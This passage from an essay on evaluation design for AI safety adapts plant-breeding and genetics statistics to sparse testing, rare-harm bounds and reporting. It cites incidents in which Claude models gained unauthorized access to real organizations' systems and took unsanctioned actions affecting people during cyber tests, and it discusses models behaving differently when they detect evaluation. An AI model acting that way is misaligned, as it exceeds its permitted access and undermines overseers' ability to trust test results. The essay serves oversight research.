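- the type of task, the language and the system prompt
- the scaffold, the tools and what the model may do with them
- the length of the session and the number of other agents involved
- whether a person approves actions before they take effect

The evaluator also has to choose what to count as one unit of use, because an agent session may contain hundreds of actions while a chat may contain only one reply. Developers hold much of this information for their own products. When other companies build products on their models, developers may see the list of tools but not whether a tool called "delete" acts on a test database or a hospital's records. Developers of open-weight models see almost nothing once people run the weights on their own machines. Usage data also cover only past use, so they won't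 include a robot arm until someone connects one to a model.

### Grouping contexts and testing only some combinations

Breeders group together environments in which varieties perform similarly. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico, for example, divides the world's wheat-growing areas into about a dozen "mega-environments" by conditions such as water supply and temperature. Within a group, a few sites can represent many. If varieties rank differently in two groups, breeders can select separately for each.

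In Alt's six robotics settings, the models' rates correlate at 0.92 between the two chat settings and at 0.92 to 0.96 among the three settings where models write robot commands. Correlations between these two groups are only 0.45 to 0.80, and the image setting falls in between. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore test one setting from each group and spend the rest of the budget on new tasks.

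This grouping is suitable for comparing models but not for estimating their harmful rates. The text log and the simulator are in the same group, yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's harmful rate is 48% in one and 80% in the other. The groups are also provisional because they are based on only six models.

The third step is to test each variety in only some environments, which breeders call sparse testing. Six models and ten contexts make 60 cells. Running three models in each context takes only 30 cells, and the models can be assigned so that each one appears in five contexts and every pair appears together in exactly two. This overlap is essential, because otherwise a model may look safe only because its contexts were easy. Many entries on the coding-agent leaderboards described earlier have this problem.

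Full crossing, with all six models run in five contexts, also takes 30 cells, and it compares the models with about 25% more precision than sparse testing because every comparison uses the same contexts. The sparse design covers twice as many contexts, so it gives better estimates of overall rates and is more likely to include a dangerous setting. I would use full crossing to choose between a few models and sparse testing to survey many contexts.

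Breeders can partly fill in the missing cells with results from genetically related varieties. This is riskier for AI because related models do not always behave alike. A prediction for an untested cell is also poor evidence that the model does nothing dangerous there.

### Ruling out rare harm

An evaluation can rank models very reliably and still miss a context in which one of them does serious damage. If a model acts unsafely 20 percentage points more often than expected in one context out of 200, this adds about 2 squared percentage points to the variance of its rates across all contexts. In the worked example, the interaction component is about 62 after subtracting noise. G would therefore be nearly the same whether or not the evaluation included that context.

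The number of runs in each cell is one limit on how rare a harm an evaluation can rule out. If a model acts unsafely with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no unsafe action in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 runs, this chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so seeing no unsafe action in 300 runs gives a 95% upper limit on *p* of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs with no unsafe action.

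The other limit is the number of contexts. If one context in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of *k* contexts includes no dangerous ones with probability 0.995ᵏ, which falls below 5% at 598 contexts. If there were only 200 contexts in total, testing 190 different ones would be enough. A million runs in 50 contexts could establish very low rates in those 50, but there would still be a 78% chance that none of them was dangerous.

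Even if a test includes a dangerous context, the model may behave safely in it. If the model acts unsafely in 10% of runs there, an evaluator needs 29 runs in that context for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe action. To have a 95% chance of both finding the context and seeing the behavior, the evaluator could run 628 contexts 29 times each, or 5,990 contexts once each. The second plan needs about a third as many runs but almost ten times as many contexts.

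### Random sampling and deliberate search

Random sampling takes very many contexts to find rare dangers, so evaluators also search for them deliberately. They write scenarios meant to elicit dangerous behavior, vary the ones that seem to work and look closely at suspicious cases. A good search may find in a day a failure that a year of random sampling would miss. But its success rate depends on the searcher's skill, so it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in use.

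A search can also miss whole sets of relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them in more detail. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

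Four incidents occurred in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity for failure. A meaningful failure rate would therefore divide the number of incidents by the number of runs with the same misconfiguration. The same partner built the evaluations that produced all four incidents, so they may amount to one dangerous context rather than four.

Estimating harm requires both a search for settings in which a model misbehaves and a random sample of usage data to measure how common those settings are. Suppose a search finds a setting in which a model deletes files without permission in 20% of runs. If one session in 10,000 in the usage sample has this setting, the model would delete files this way in about one in 50,000 sessions, or 20 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

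### When a cell should borrow from other cells

With hundreds of contexts, many cells will contain only a few runs. An evaluator can estimate each cell from its own runs, which may give a very noisy estimate, or pool it with other cells, which may hide a real difference.

Geneticists have the same choice when the effect of a gene variant may differ between men and women. Weine, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive a rule for this choice in *Tradeoffs in Modeling Context Dependency in Complex Trait Genetics*. An estimate of the effect in men is unbiased but noisy if it uses only men's data. Adding women's data reduces the noise but biases the estimate toward the effect in women. The rule is to use the estimate with the smaller mean squared error (the squared bias plus the variance).

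In the simplest case, both contexts have estimates with the same variance *V*, and the true values differ by *D*. The pooled estimate is then off by *D*/2 but has a variance of only *V*/2. Separate estimates are better when

*D*²/4 + *V*/2 > *V*, or *D* > √(2*V*).

For a model with an unsafe-action rate near 30%, the threshold is about 9 points with 50 runs in each of two contexts, and about 3 points with 500 runs in each. The evaluator doesn't know the true difference, so they have to subtract the noise and estimate it before applying the rule.

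Weine and colleagues applied their rule to 27 human traits. For most traits, separate data gave a better estimate than pooled data for at most 0.1% of gene variants in men. The share was much higher among variants with strong evidence of an effect in men, reaching 62% for creatinine and 100% for testosterone. In AI evaluations, interactions are often large and runs are easy to repeat, so a cell's own data should give the better estimate more often. There would be little reason to pool in *Propensity Inference*, where most cells had more than 1,000 runs and interaction was the largest component.

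Pooling becomes more useful when many effects share a pattern. A common pattern in human traits is amplification, in which many genetic variants have larger effects in one context than in the other. Weine and colleagues argue that looking at all the variants together can reveal such a pattern even if no single variant provides clear evidence. Similarly, if giving a model tools multiplied the odds of many kinds of unsafe action by about the same factor, an evaluator could estimate that factor from all of them, even though each might be too rare to study alone.

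A hierarchical model avoids the all-or-nothing choice by estimating how much cells really differ and using this to decide how far each one should borrow. In a simple version, the weight on a cell's own rate is

V(interaction) / [V(interaction) + V(noise)/runs],

and the remaining weight goes to the rate that the model effect and context effect predict. In the worked example, B's rate in context 3 was 50% and the prediction was 40%. With 50 runs, the cell's own rate gets a weight of 0.62, so the estimate is about 46%. With 10 runs it would be about 42%, and with 500 about 49%.

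Borrowing data across cells with a hierarchical model makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can dangerously understate the risk in the worst cells by pulling an alarming result toward the others. Mean squared error also treats underestimating a risk as no worse than overestimating it. If a cell has no unsafe actions in 20 runs, its own data are consistent with an unsafe-action rate of up to 14%. A hierarchical model may give an upper limit close to zero because the neighboring cells were clean, which assumes that this context resembles them. Borrowing is therefore reasonable for ranking models and describing typical behavior, but a claim that a particular setting is safe should rest on runs in that setting. Scenarios found by deliberate search should be excluded from the pooled data because the searcher chose them for being unusual.

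### What a report should contain

*Safety Under Scaffolding* proposes a scorecard with one row for each type of safety and one column for each way of running the model, and deliberately leaves out an overall score. It also reports the "number needed to harm", a measure borrowed from medicine and calculated as 1 divided by the drop in the safe rate. Under map-reduce, the safe rate falls by an average of 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions, which is easier to understand than a variance share.

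Evaluators should report the number of runs and the rate for each cell, and mention the worst cell separately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of one cybersecurity test, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%). The test deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. If this had been one of 200 equally weighted cells and the other 199 had shown no such actions, the average rate would have been 0.1%. Evaluators should also rerun the worst cell and report both results, to avoid the circular analysis described earlier.

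Intervals for an overall rate should reflect the number of contexts. In the worked example, model A's average is 20%. The 95% interval runs from about 14% to 26% if the three contexts are the only ones that matter, but from 0% to about 45% if they are a sample from many. Using the first interval for a claim about new contexts greatly understates the uncertainty.

Finally, a report should list the contexts it left out and their share of use. If the tested contexts cover 82% of sessions and have an average unsafe rate of 0.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 18.4% unless the evaluator assumes something about the other 18%. The assumption will often be sensible, but readers can judge it only if they know how much the overall rate depends on it.

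### How far current practice reaches

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to make claims about untested settings. It separates "pervasive" misalignment from "context-dependent" misalignment, which roughly matches the difference between a model effect and a model-by-context interaction. Anthropic considers unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

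METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

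A capability argument can extend to untested contexts without a large sample of contexts, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan cannot do so in any setting. This argument depends on testing the model with the best tools and scaffolds it might have, and it weakens as models become more capable. An argument from good behavior needs broad coverage of contexts. METR's assessment suggests that current practice supports capability arguments much better than arguments from good behavior.

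Jurkovic and colleagues describe their assessment as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the assessment, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside readers could not have reached the same judgment.

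Covering many contexts helps less if models treat them as tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that internal signals linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Yet cheema found little in Anthropic's documentation about whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. Evaluators need to know both to use a measured rate to predict behavior in real use.

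Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more generally that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A developer could use the calculations above to make such a claim. If it drew 600 contexts at random from last month's agent sessions, ran the model 300 times in each and found no unsafe actions, it could claim with 95% confidence that no more than about one context in 190 has an unsafe rate above 1%. This would take 180,000 runs for one model, and a 1% limit would still be far too high for a catastrophic action.
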